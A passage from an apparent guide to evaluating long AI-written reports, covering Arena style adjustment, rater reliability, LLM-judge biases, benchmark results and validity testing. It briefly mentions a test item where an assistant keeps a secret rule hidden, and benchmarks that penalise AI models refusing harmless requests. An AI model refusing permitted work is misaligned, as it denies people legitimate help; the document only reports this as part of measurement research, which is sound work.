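A single rating per system also predictably understates how often the better of two closely related models wins. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. When two answers are nearly the same, people probably judge them on the few details that differ, so a small improvement wins more often.

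The size of this effect depended partly on how the researchers treated ties. For versions of the same model, votes were 1.37 times as decisive as predicted when they dropped ties, and 1.19 times when they counted ties as half wins. Correcting for the effect barely changed the ranking. The effect matters more when comparing a new version of a system with the old one, which is better done directly than by subtracting their ratings.

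### Adjusting for length and formatting

People who vote on a public site may reward an answer for being long and neatly laid out. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, August 2024) describes how the group that ran Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, tried to separate style from substance. The group extended its Bradley–Terry model to include the differences between two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The model estimates the effect of each difference on votes at the same time as the ratings. A system's adjusted rating is meant to show how it would do against an opponent with the same style.

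They measured each difference relative to the two answers' combined total. A 20-word gap hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 words, but it matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the other three. An answer one standard deviation longer (a typical difference in length) had about 28% better odds of winning, equivalent to roughly 43 Elo points. When the group left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

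The adjustment moved some well-known models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Rank after adjusting for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

LMSYS warned against reading the adjusted ranking as the true one. A longer answer may win because it is padded or because it explains more, and the votes alone don't show which. If good systems write longer answers because they are more thorough, the adjustment takes away some of the credit they deserve.

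The best test so far comes from Compar:IA. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted its ranking for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. On the site's own adjusted ranking in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to first, and Mistral Medium 2508 fell from second to 28th. Adjusting for formatting made the ranking agree slightly less well with all seven tests of ability that the researchers compared it with, none of which depend on votes, though every difference was small enough to be chance. They recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

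They also found that the advantage of bold text was much smaller in longer conversations. With the other features taken into account, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 16% better odds after a single question but only 3% after several. People who spend longer with a system may rely less on appearances, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

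*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025. The study's own votes gave an estimated length effect of 0.17 in one stage and 0.39 in another, so evaluators shouldn't use an estimate from someone else's ranking. In August 2025, Arena returned to the unadjusted method for answers based on web searches, after noticing that style had different effects there.

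The officers have too few comparisons for a statistical adjustment, but they can run an experiment that the public sites haven't. They could put a report into a plain template without changing a word, give some councillors the plain version and others the original, and compare the results. If Report A wins only in its original layout, the councillors are choosing it for its layout.

### How many raters

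Averaging several raters' scores improves reliability because their individual errors partly cancel. Suppose one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.4. This means that 40% of the variation in the scores reflects differences between reports that raters would generally recognise, and 60% is due to the particular rater, mood or luck. With four independent raters, the 60% shrinks to a quarter of its size, or 15, while the 40 stays the same. The reliability of the average is then 40 ÷ (40 + 15), or 0.73. The general rule is the *Spearman–Brown formula*, where r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters:

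- reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Raters | If one rater's reliability is 0.4 | If one rater's reliability is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The first few extra raters help most. Going from one to four adds 0.33 to the reliability in the middle column, while going from eight to sixteen adds only 0.07. Better instructions can help as much as more raters. If a clearer rubric raised one rater's reliability from 0.4 to 0.6, two raters together would be slightly more reliable than four were before.

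The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all sixteen councillors believe Report A's winter range because it is written confidently, their average will be highly reliable but wrong. The assumption also fails if raters talk to each other first, because sixteen people who defer to the transport manager provide little more evidence than the manager alone.

If the council wants to know which AI system writes better reports in general, the money for twelve judgements could cover four questions with three raters each or twelve questions with one rater each. Twelve questions usually give a better estimate, because a system that does well on buses may do badly on housing, and extra raters on the same question can't reveal that. A few questions should still have two or more raters so that the officers can measure agreement. If the council only has to choose between these two reports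 on buses, all the judgements should go to them.

### Noise and disagreement about values

Averaging ratings is the right way to handle noise, but raters also differ because they want different things. Suppose three transport officers give Report A a 9 for its broad coverage, and three finance officers give it a 3 because they can't rely on its figures. All six give Report B a 6. Both reports average 6, so the averages don't show the disagreement over Report A. Adding more officers from both departments would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect either group's opinion of Report A.

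Low agreement can come from noise or from a stable difference between raters. To find out which, the officers can ask the same people to score a few reports again two weeks later, without their notes. If each person's scores change as much between the two occasions as scores differ between people, the disagreement is mostly noise, and more raters or clearer instructions will help. If the transport officers still give 9 and the finance officers still give 3, the difference is stable.

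A stable difference between the groups may come from missing information rather than different values. The transport officers may not know that the winter range is wrong. The officers should first correct the facts, show everyone the same evidence and ask for new scores. If the two groups still disagree when both know about the error, they probably differ over how much accuracy matters compared with coverage. Written reasons can also help identify the cause of a disagreement. GDPval's 71% doesn't show whether graders were careless or disagreed about the importance of polish, but their justifications might.

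Public votes are much harder to interpret. The Compar:IA data have no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't tell which votes came from the same person. Bakshi and colleagues note that differences between voters could help explain why related models beat each other so decisively, but that Arena's votes aren't enough to determine whether they do.

Scores from the Bradley–Terry model don't show whether people disagree about values or just find the choice difficult. Report A comes out 70 points ahead if every councillor finds the choice difficult and picks it 60% of the time, and also if 60% of councillors always prefer it and 40% always prefer Report B. More careful reading might settle the first case, but in the second, a large minority would consistently get the report they like less.

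With three reports, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of the councillors rank the reports A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The model gives all three reports the same rating, just as it would if nobody had a preference.

When the groups want different things, the officers should publish each group's results separately and say how many people are in each. Someone then has to decide whose priorities count, perhaps by giving the most weight to the people who will use the report. For the bus purchase, those people are the councillors. If they disagree, the officers could give them both reports and a list of the known errors and omissions.

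## Using an AI model as the judge

The experts who graded GDPval needed over an hour for each comparison. A model judge can compare two reports in minutes, so people use one when they have thousands of outputs to score. Its agreement with experts depends on the model, the kind of work and the set-up.

### From prompt to score

To have a model judge compare Reports A and B, the officers would take these steps:

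1. Write a prompt that contains the council's request and both reports, without the names of the AI systems.
2. Add the criteria, or ask only which report is better.
3. Add any reference material, such as the winter range a neighbouring council recorded.
4. Ask for a short explanation and a verdict in a fixed format, so that a program can extract it.
5. Run the prompt again with the reports in the opposite order.
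6. Repeat both runs a few times and combine the verdicts.

Scoring one report at a time works the same way, except that there is no order to swap. Repeated runs help because the same prompt can produce different verdicts. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), general-purpose model judges from 2026 repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts. Extra runs average out this variation, but they can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

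Some runs produce no verdict. Chen and colleagues found that prompts were sometimes too long for a model to take in, and that some models refused to score reports about criminal law. They counted these failures as wrong answers. It is better to report the failures separately as well, because a shorter prompt or another model might fix them.

### Position, length and self-preference

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an output because of its place in the prompt. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured it in 21 judges by showing them every pair of answers in both orders and checking how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found no position bias in any of the 2026 general-purpose judges it tested.

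Position bias may still be a problem with long outputs. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, the judge's choice changed for between 11% of pairs (Kimi K2.6) and 79% (GPT-4o-mini). Random choice would give 50%. *BayesJudge* (2026) had found negligible position bias in DeepSeek V4 Flash on short summaries, but here its choice changed for 62% of pairs. Length may not be the only cause, because creative writing is also harder to judge than a summary. The officers should test a judge on texts like their own.

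The usual correction is to have the judge compare the reports in both orders, then either average the results or, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, record contradictory verdicts as a tie. This removes the advantage of going first, but it can't recover information missing from the judge's verdicts. For example, a judge that always picks the first report would produce only ties. *OSCAR* (2026) found that averaging both orders could also make a judge look worse than it was at telling strong answers from weak ones, and instead estimates the effect of position separately.

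*Length bias* is a tendency to favour longer outputs even when the extra text adds nothing. A judge may also prefer long answers because they are more thorough, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on answers padded with filler and on answers made worse by cutting them short. Three of the five judges clearly favoured the padded versions, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. A Claude model slightly favoured the unpadded ones, at −0.12. These four judges preferred the complete answer to the shortened one at least 88% of the time.

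Some newer judges still have length bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found strong length bias in cheap judges and none in the most capable ones, but *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found some in 2026 models. A common correction is to tell the judge to penalise unnecessary length. Evaluators can also adjust for length statistically, but this has the same weakness as with human votes. Telling padding from thoroughness takes some trusted human labels or a designed test, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows. For such a test, the officers could compare Report B with its padded copy.

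*Self-preference bias* is a judge model's tendency to favour its own writing more than the quality deserves. A high win rate for the judge's own work doesn't prove bias, because that work may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore uses cases where the judge's own answer is the worse one, and compares how often the judge wrongly picks it with how often it wrongly picks a similarly bad answer by another model. If the rates are 30% for its own answer and 25% for the other model's, self-preference accounts for five percentage points and difficulty with the question accounts for the other 25.

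Judges may also favour models from the same company, a bias that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) calls family preference. The usual remedy is to use judges from several companies. Artificial Analysis tested three recent judges of legal work, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, for this bias. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reports that the bias was minimal, but the company still averages the three judges' verdicts.

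### LongJudgeBench

A judge can still be wrong after these biases are removed. The broadest test of model judges on long outputs is LongJudgeBench, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026. Its outputs average about 9,250 tokens, and the model judges had to match judgements made by people with relevant training.

| Dataset | Outputs | Average tokens | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 200 research reports in Chinese | 18,000 | Three experts scored each report on four dimensions |
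| RealDeepResearch | 640 reports in Chinese or English, with their tables and figures | 10,100 | Two raters scored structure, presentation and bias |
| SurGE | 164 surveys of computer-science research | 28,800 | Two researchers ranked four surveys on each topic |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 526 pieces of creative writing | 3,500 | Professional evaluators scored both pieces in each pair |
| VerifyBench | 316 worked answers | 3,100 | At least two raters decided whether the answer matched a reference |
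| MA | 120 AI-written medical reviews | 4,800 | Eight graduate students compared pairs for insight |

Chen and colleagues tested eight judges, made up of seven models with one run both with and without extended reasoning. Each judge worked in four set-ups: with no help, with a rubric, with reference material such as an expert's report, and with both. The next table shows the percentage of judgements that matched the human ones, averaged over the eight judges. Creative writing had no suitable references.

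| Task | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 55 | 71 | 63 | 70 |
| RealDeepResearch | 42 | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| SurGE, structure | 55 | 62 | 61 | 49 |
| SurGE, content | 58 | 49 | 54 | 53 |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 58 | 58 | – | – |
| VerifyBench | 55 | 55 | 82 | 78 |
| MA | 52 | 48 | 50 | 50 |

The judges also differed widely from one another. These averages leave out creative writing so that every column covers the same tasks:

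| Judge | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58 | 62 | 67 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60 | 58 | 67 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61 | 62 | 65 | 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59 | 62 | 61 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53 | 55 | 59 | 61 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 47 | 49 | 55 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 53 | 48 | 45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37 | 42 | 47 | 56 |

Chen and colleagues are too harsh when they describe the overall average of 56% as only slightly above a random baseline of 50%. On most of the tasks, a judge can also produce a tie, which counts as correct only if the humans tied too. If the experts always prefer one report, a judge that gives both reports the same score in 30% of pairs and guesses in the rest will be right only 35% of the time. The 50% baseline does apply to a judge that guesses on VerifyBench, where each answer is either correct or not.

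Rank correlation is a fairer measure. It is 1 when the judge and the experts put reports in the same order and about 0 when the judge guesses. On RealDeepResearch, 20 of the 32 combinations of judge and set-up were right less than half the time, yet all 32 had a positive rank correlation, from 0.18 to 0.38, which means they agreed weakly with the experts. GPT-5.2 did much worse on the content of the SurGE surveys. Its correlations there ran from −0.07 to −0.40, so it tended to rank the surveys in the opposite order to the experts.

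Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench, probably because the experts had scored the reports on explicit dimensions that a rubric could include. The average rank correlation there also rose from 0.37 to 0.49, so fewer ties don't fully explain the gain. With a rubric, the judges matched the experts' average score 71% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 68% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the judges, because an average of three experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's score.

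Rubrics lowered accuracy on SurGE content and on the medical reviews. A plausible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that a criterion such as "analytical depth" names a quality to look for but doesn't supply the medical knowledge needed to recognise it.

Judges given a reference had the highest average of the four set-ups, but nearly all of that lead came from VerifyBench, where the reference is an answer key. Without VerifyBench and creative writing, judges averaged 55% with rubrics, 54% with references and 52% with no help. A reference is therefore much less useful for judging a report with no single correct answer than the overall average suggests.

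In two of the failures, Qwen3-Max scored a long answer much higher than people did. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but had only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, and people gave it 5.87. In the other, Qwen3-Max confused two similarly named web technologies and gave 8.85 to an answer about the wrong one, which people scored at 5.37. A judge might similarly overrate a thorough-looking bus report that hardly discussed the council's own routes.

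Longer outputs weren't always harder to judge. Accuracy generally fell with length on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench, but not on the other three datasets.

These scores don't cover the best judges available now. The study included no Claude or Gemini models, and its newest OpenAI model was GPT-5.2, which predates GPT-6 Sol. Newer models may do much better, but they need testing on the same kind of work, since GPT-5.2 did worse than several cheaper models.

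### Checking one criterion at a time

Model judges do far better when they only decide whether an output meets one concrete requirement. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built RuVerBench from 2,458 such decisions. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and 843 concern records of AI agents writing software, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every item separately, agreed on 90.4% and then settled their disagreements.

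On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, compared with an average of 94.5% for the two human groups. On coding, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and the human groups 90.5%. The comparison slightly favours the people because the answer key was based on their own labels. Nine of the 18 models scored above 90% on reports, while the small Llama 3.1 8B got 51.6%, little better than guessing. Small models also did badly as judges in the tests by Bagaria and colleagues.

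RuVerBench is easier than many real rubrics because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous or made up of several conditions. Even so, a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would make one or two mistakes on a typical 26-item rubric for a research report. The models mainly erred by accepting partial evidence as enough or by demanding something the criterion didn't ask for. In one example, an assistant refused to reveal a password-like key but mentioned the secret rule that forbade it. The judge decided that the assistant had kept the rule secret because it had kept the key secret.

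The best judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mostly made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16% on reports and 21% on coding. The officers could therefore run two judges from different companies and check by hand the cases where the judges disagree.

Peng and colleagues also tested the set-up on a fifth of the data with six models. Telling the judge to be strict changed coding scores by between −9 and +12 points, so even sensible-sounding instructions need testing. Asking about several criteria in one prompt saved money and made little difference on reports. But on coding, every model lost accuracy once a prompt contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Majority voting helped up to about three to five votes, and more votes added very little.

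### A judge that overrated newer models

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, to a standard a paying client would accept. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that evaluators judged 15.8% of Claude Fable 5's deliverables at least as good as the professional's, up from 2.5% for the best system when the index began less than a year earlier.

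Human evaluation is expensive, so the center built a model judge that opened both deliverables in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. It set the judge's threshold so that the acceptance rate for four earlier models roughly matched the 3.3% that people had accepted. Then it tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
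|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's ranking of the models was still close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But its percentages made GPT-5.5 look almost three times as capable as it was.

The Center for AI Safety kept its human judges because grading this work requires skills that AI agents still lack. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A grader has to inspect the 3D file to notice the difference, so a judge that can't use the software well will miss it. Such a judge could also miss broken formulas in a tidy-looking spreadsheet of bus costs.

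### Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval

OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with one another. Artificial Analysis still uses AI models for all the grading in its version, GDPval-AA. Each AI system attempts the 220 public tasks once, with web access and a computer for running code. The judge then receives the task, its reference files and two systems' deliverables, in random order and with the systems' names removed, and picks the deliverable that responds better to the task.

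The first version used Gemini 3 Pro as its only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Version 2.1 uses GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. A program assigns each pairwise comparison to only one of them, and Gemini takes every comparison that involves audio or video. The judge receives documents as both text and images, so it can consider layout, but it doesn't use the files as a client would.

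Artificial Analysis turns the verdicts into ratings with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that also allows for differences in judge quality. It counts ties as half-wins and fixes one DeepSeek model's rating at 1,600. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. Even a real ten-point lead would mean winning only about 51% of comparisons.

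Unlike the original GDPval, GDPval-AA compares AI systems only with one another, so a rating of 1,866 doesn't show whether a client would accept the work. Using a panel of judges should reduce any preference judges have for models from their own family, but a Claude model still judges some of the comparisons involving Claude.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

If people label a sample of outputs, the officers can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct its total. They need two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct medical tests:

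- true share of good outputs = (share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 accepts 70% of reports, the estimated share of good reports is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. This matches the acceptance rate: if 60 of 100 reports are good, the judge accepts 54 of them and 16 of the 40 bad ones, for a total of 70.

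With these error rates, the uncorrected figure is too high when fewer than 80% of reports are good and too low when more are. Differences between systems also look half as large as they are. If 60% of one system's reports and 80% of another's are good, the judge will accept 70% of the first system's reports and 80% of the second's.

The corrected estimate needs a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 reports, and experts label 100 of them chosen at random and find 60 good. Lee and colleagues' method gives an estimate of 60%, plus or minus about 16 points. The expert labels alone would give a margin of about 10 points. Correction is only worthwhile with a more accurate judge than this one.

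More model verdicts wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small human sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes the same limit. A judge that accepts everything can look accurate when most reports are good, but its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the formula divides by zero.

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the labels. It starts with the share of good reports in the human-labeled sample, then adjusts it based on the difference in the judge's acceptance rate between that sample and the full set. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less informative. In Fiedler's simulations (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026), a version of this method stayed more accurate than the older formula as judges got worse.

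With the older formula, evaluators can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new system, but only if those rates stay the same. Suppose a new system writes more persuasively, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.6 to 0.4, while 60 of every 100 reports are still good. The judge now accepts 54 of the good reports and 24 of the bad ones, or 78% in total. With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.78 + 0.6 − 1) ÷ 0.5, or 76%. The raw figure rose by 8 points and the corrected one by 16, although quality hadn't changed.

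Something similar seems to have happened with the Remote Labor Index. The judge accepted about 3% of all projects by the earlier models, so it wrongly accepted at most about 3% of the unacceptable ones. For GPT-5.5, even if the judge accepted every project that people accepted, it must also have accepted at least 12% of those they rejected. The judge's rate of false acceptances was therefore at least four times as high for GPT-5.5 as for the earlier models.

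In an extreme case, Fiedler found that Mistral Large's accuracy as a judge varied with which model had answered a set of biology questions. The questions had an answer key, and the judge's score was sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, which may have been no better than chance. One comparison that used the same error rates for different models ranked the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

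People often have to assume that an AI judge's error rates on labelled examples also apply to unlabelled ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from scientific peer reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.87 and its specificity 0.97, and the researchers used those figures to correct results from 65,704 pairs. The labelled sample had no pairs in which people wrote both comments, so the paper describes using GPT-5.4 on those pairs as plausible but untested.

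The officers should therefore label a fresh sample from each new AI system and measure the judge's error rates on it. If the rates clearly differ from the old ones, they need to correct each system's results using that system's own sample. Similar rates are reassuring, but with only 20 or 30 labels, the officers could easily miss a large difference. If the council can't get more labels, its experts would do better to grade the reports themselves, using the model judge to flag passages to check.

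## Testing whether a score measures quality

Correcting a model judge against expert labels brings its results closer to the experts', but it can't show that the experts were measuring quality. If they gave a report a higher accuracy score because it was well written, a perfectly corrected judge would do the same. Any score, whether it comes from a person, a model or a count, therefore needs evidence of what it measures.

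### Five kinds of evidence

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought together tests that social scientists use for things nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. Five of them suit long AI outputs, and each can produce a result that counts against the score:

| Evidence | What the officers could check | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|---|
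| Content | Whether the score covers everything in their definition of a useful report, and nothing else | A report gets full marks despite a fault that would mislead councillors |
| Convergent | Whether rated accuracy rises with the share of claims that hold up | The two barely agree |
| Discriminant | Whether rated accuracy is distinct from rated clarity | Rated accuracy follows clarity more closely than it follows the claim check |
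| Predictive | Whether reports with high scores need fewer corrections later | High and low scorers need equally many |
| Consequential | What writers and councillors do once they know about the score | Reports get longer but no more useful |

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. A score can also be valid for one use and not for another. A clarity rating might help the officers choose between two drafts but be useless for deciding whether to buy buses.

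Researchers often skip these checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers that introduced 445 benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) for language models. The reviewers used keywords and an AI model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts then made the final selection and read those papers. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, even counting authors' own arguments as evidence. Of the papers reviewed, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

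Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Content evidence is the easiest to collect because it needs no new scores. The officers compare their written definition with what the instrument gives points for, which are two of the four levels that Wallach and colleagues separate. One good method is to ask a colleague to invent a bad report that would get full marks. The officers' five-item rubric gives 6 points to a report that compares the total cost of electric and diesel buses over 12 years. A report could get the purchase price wrong by half and still earn all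 28 points, because no criterion requires the costs to be correct.

Claims based on a score also have to match what the test covers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

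### A small correlation table

Convergent and discriminant evidence work best together. Suppose the council has 40 reports on earlier purchases. One rater scores each report for accuracy and clarity. A clerk separately checks the claims, and a few councillors who have read only that report take a short quiz on what it said. The officers then work out how closely each pair of measures moves together, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship:

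| | Rated accuracy | Rated clarity | Claim check | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Rated clarity | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Claim check | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Quiz | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |

Rated clarity is a reasonably good measure, because it correlates 0.6 with the quiz. Rated accuracy is a poor measure, because it correlates only 0.3 with the claim check but 0.8 with rated clarity. The raters are probably reporting one general impression in both ratings, which is called the halo effect.

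The claim check and the quiz have a correlation of only 0.1, which is evidence against another explanation, that careful writers are also clear writers. If that were the reason, these two measures should also correlate strongly. Measuring both qualities in a second way helps test this explanation.

Random error lowers correlations too. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ and their errors are independent, there is a limit:

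- highest possible correlation = √(r₁ × r₂)

If all the reliabilities are 0.6, the limit is also 0.6. A correlation of 0.3 is then half of what a perfect match would produce, which is weak but not as weak as it first looks. The correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings is above the limit. Unless that is due to chance in the sample, some of it must come from errors that the ratings share, such as when a rater who is charmed by a report raises both of its ratings.

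With 40 reports, a measured correlation of 0.3 means the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.56, and a measured 0.8 means it could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.89. These ranges don't overlap, so the pattern is fairly secure. With ten reports, the ranges would overlap and the pattern would not be secure.

The claim check could also be the faulty measure, because it counts every claim equally. The officers should read the reports on which the two measures differ most before deciding which to trust.

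A halo effect is hard to prove from high correlations alone. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore used a statistical model to remove the effects of each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity, then looked for correlations in what was left. The study covered 12 model judges and 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. It found no convincing difference in halo between the judges and trained people when both used the same scoring scheme, although the judges had at first seemed to show at least as much. Asking the judge about each quality in a separate call halved the effect.

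Expectations can also influence ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of AI systems reflected their expectations more than the systems' performance. An imprecise measure of performance may explain part of this result. The study's model judge had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the consensus of three human raters, and the raters agreed with one another no better.

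### Measures that share a method

Two scores can agree because they share a flaw, so agreement with a measure that nobody has validated can be falsely reassuring. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Several such tools use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, so their scores would probably agree even though some arrests are mistaken and many crimes lead to no arrest.

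In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem by running 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with one another. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often agreed only weakly.

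Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, using the same scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. When the researchers divided the formats into just two groups, model judges and everything else, testing the same concept no longer predicted similar rankings. So the officers learn less about the bus reports when two model judges agree than when a model judge agrees with a clerk who checks the reports against the sources.

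BBQ, a widely reported bias test, seems to measure reasoning rather than bias. For example, a model might read that Maria and John went to the gym together and then have to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests.

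These results need careful interpretation because strong models tend to do well at everything, which makes different abilities look alike. Two bias tests that agree only weakly may both be sound but measure different kinds of bias. The method can also confirm that tests measure different things. Models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests that penalize refusing harmless ones, as the designers of the second kind of test had intended.

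### Changing the text on purpose

Correlations need dozens of reports, but the officers can run an alteration test with one. They take Report B, change one thing and see whether the right score moves:

| Change to Report B | Score that should fall | Scores that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the winter range by a third wherever it appears | Accuracy | Coverage, clarity |
| Delete the section on air quality | Coverage | Accuracy |
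| Add 500 words that repeat earlier points | Clarity | Accuracy, coverage |
| Put the sections in a random order | Clarity | Accuracy, coverage |
| Reword three paragraphs without changing their meaning | None | All |

The officers should write down the expected results first, because surprises are easy to explain away afterwards. Reordering needs the most thought, because if each section stands alone, a new order may do no harm, and an unchanged clarity score would then be correct.

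*BabelJudge* (2026) automates several of these changes. It cuts off the end of a text, shuffles sentences, corrupts numbers, deletes names and adds repetition. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), an AI model adds factual errors in stages while keeping the writing fluent, so a good accuracy score should fall a little further at each stage. Adding errors in stages is more informative than adding a single large error, which even a poor judge might catch.

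A fair test needs harmless changes as well as harmful ones, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes both. A judge that gives every report 7 out of 10 would pass a test with only harmless changes. Harmful changes would expose that judge, but not one that lowers its score after any edit.

Much of the research on judges' biases tests only harmless edits, which leave the right answer unchanged. *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), also tested edits that change the right answer. Seven model judges had to decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and human annotators established which edits changed the right answer. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that called for a different verdict.

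The judges were better at noticing when a claim had been changed to cover more cases than when it had been changed to sound more certain. The gap was about 12 percentage points, and all seven judges showed it. For example, if a report says that electric buses "may cut maintenance costs on flat routes", a judge would be more likely to object to changing "flat routes" to "all routes" than to changing "may cut" to "will substantially cut". This matters for the council because exaggerated certainty could easily mislead councillors.

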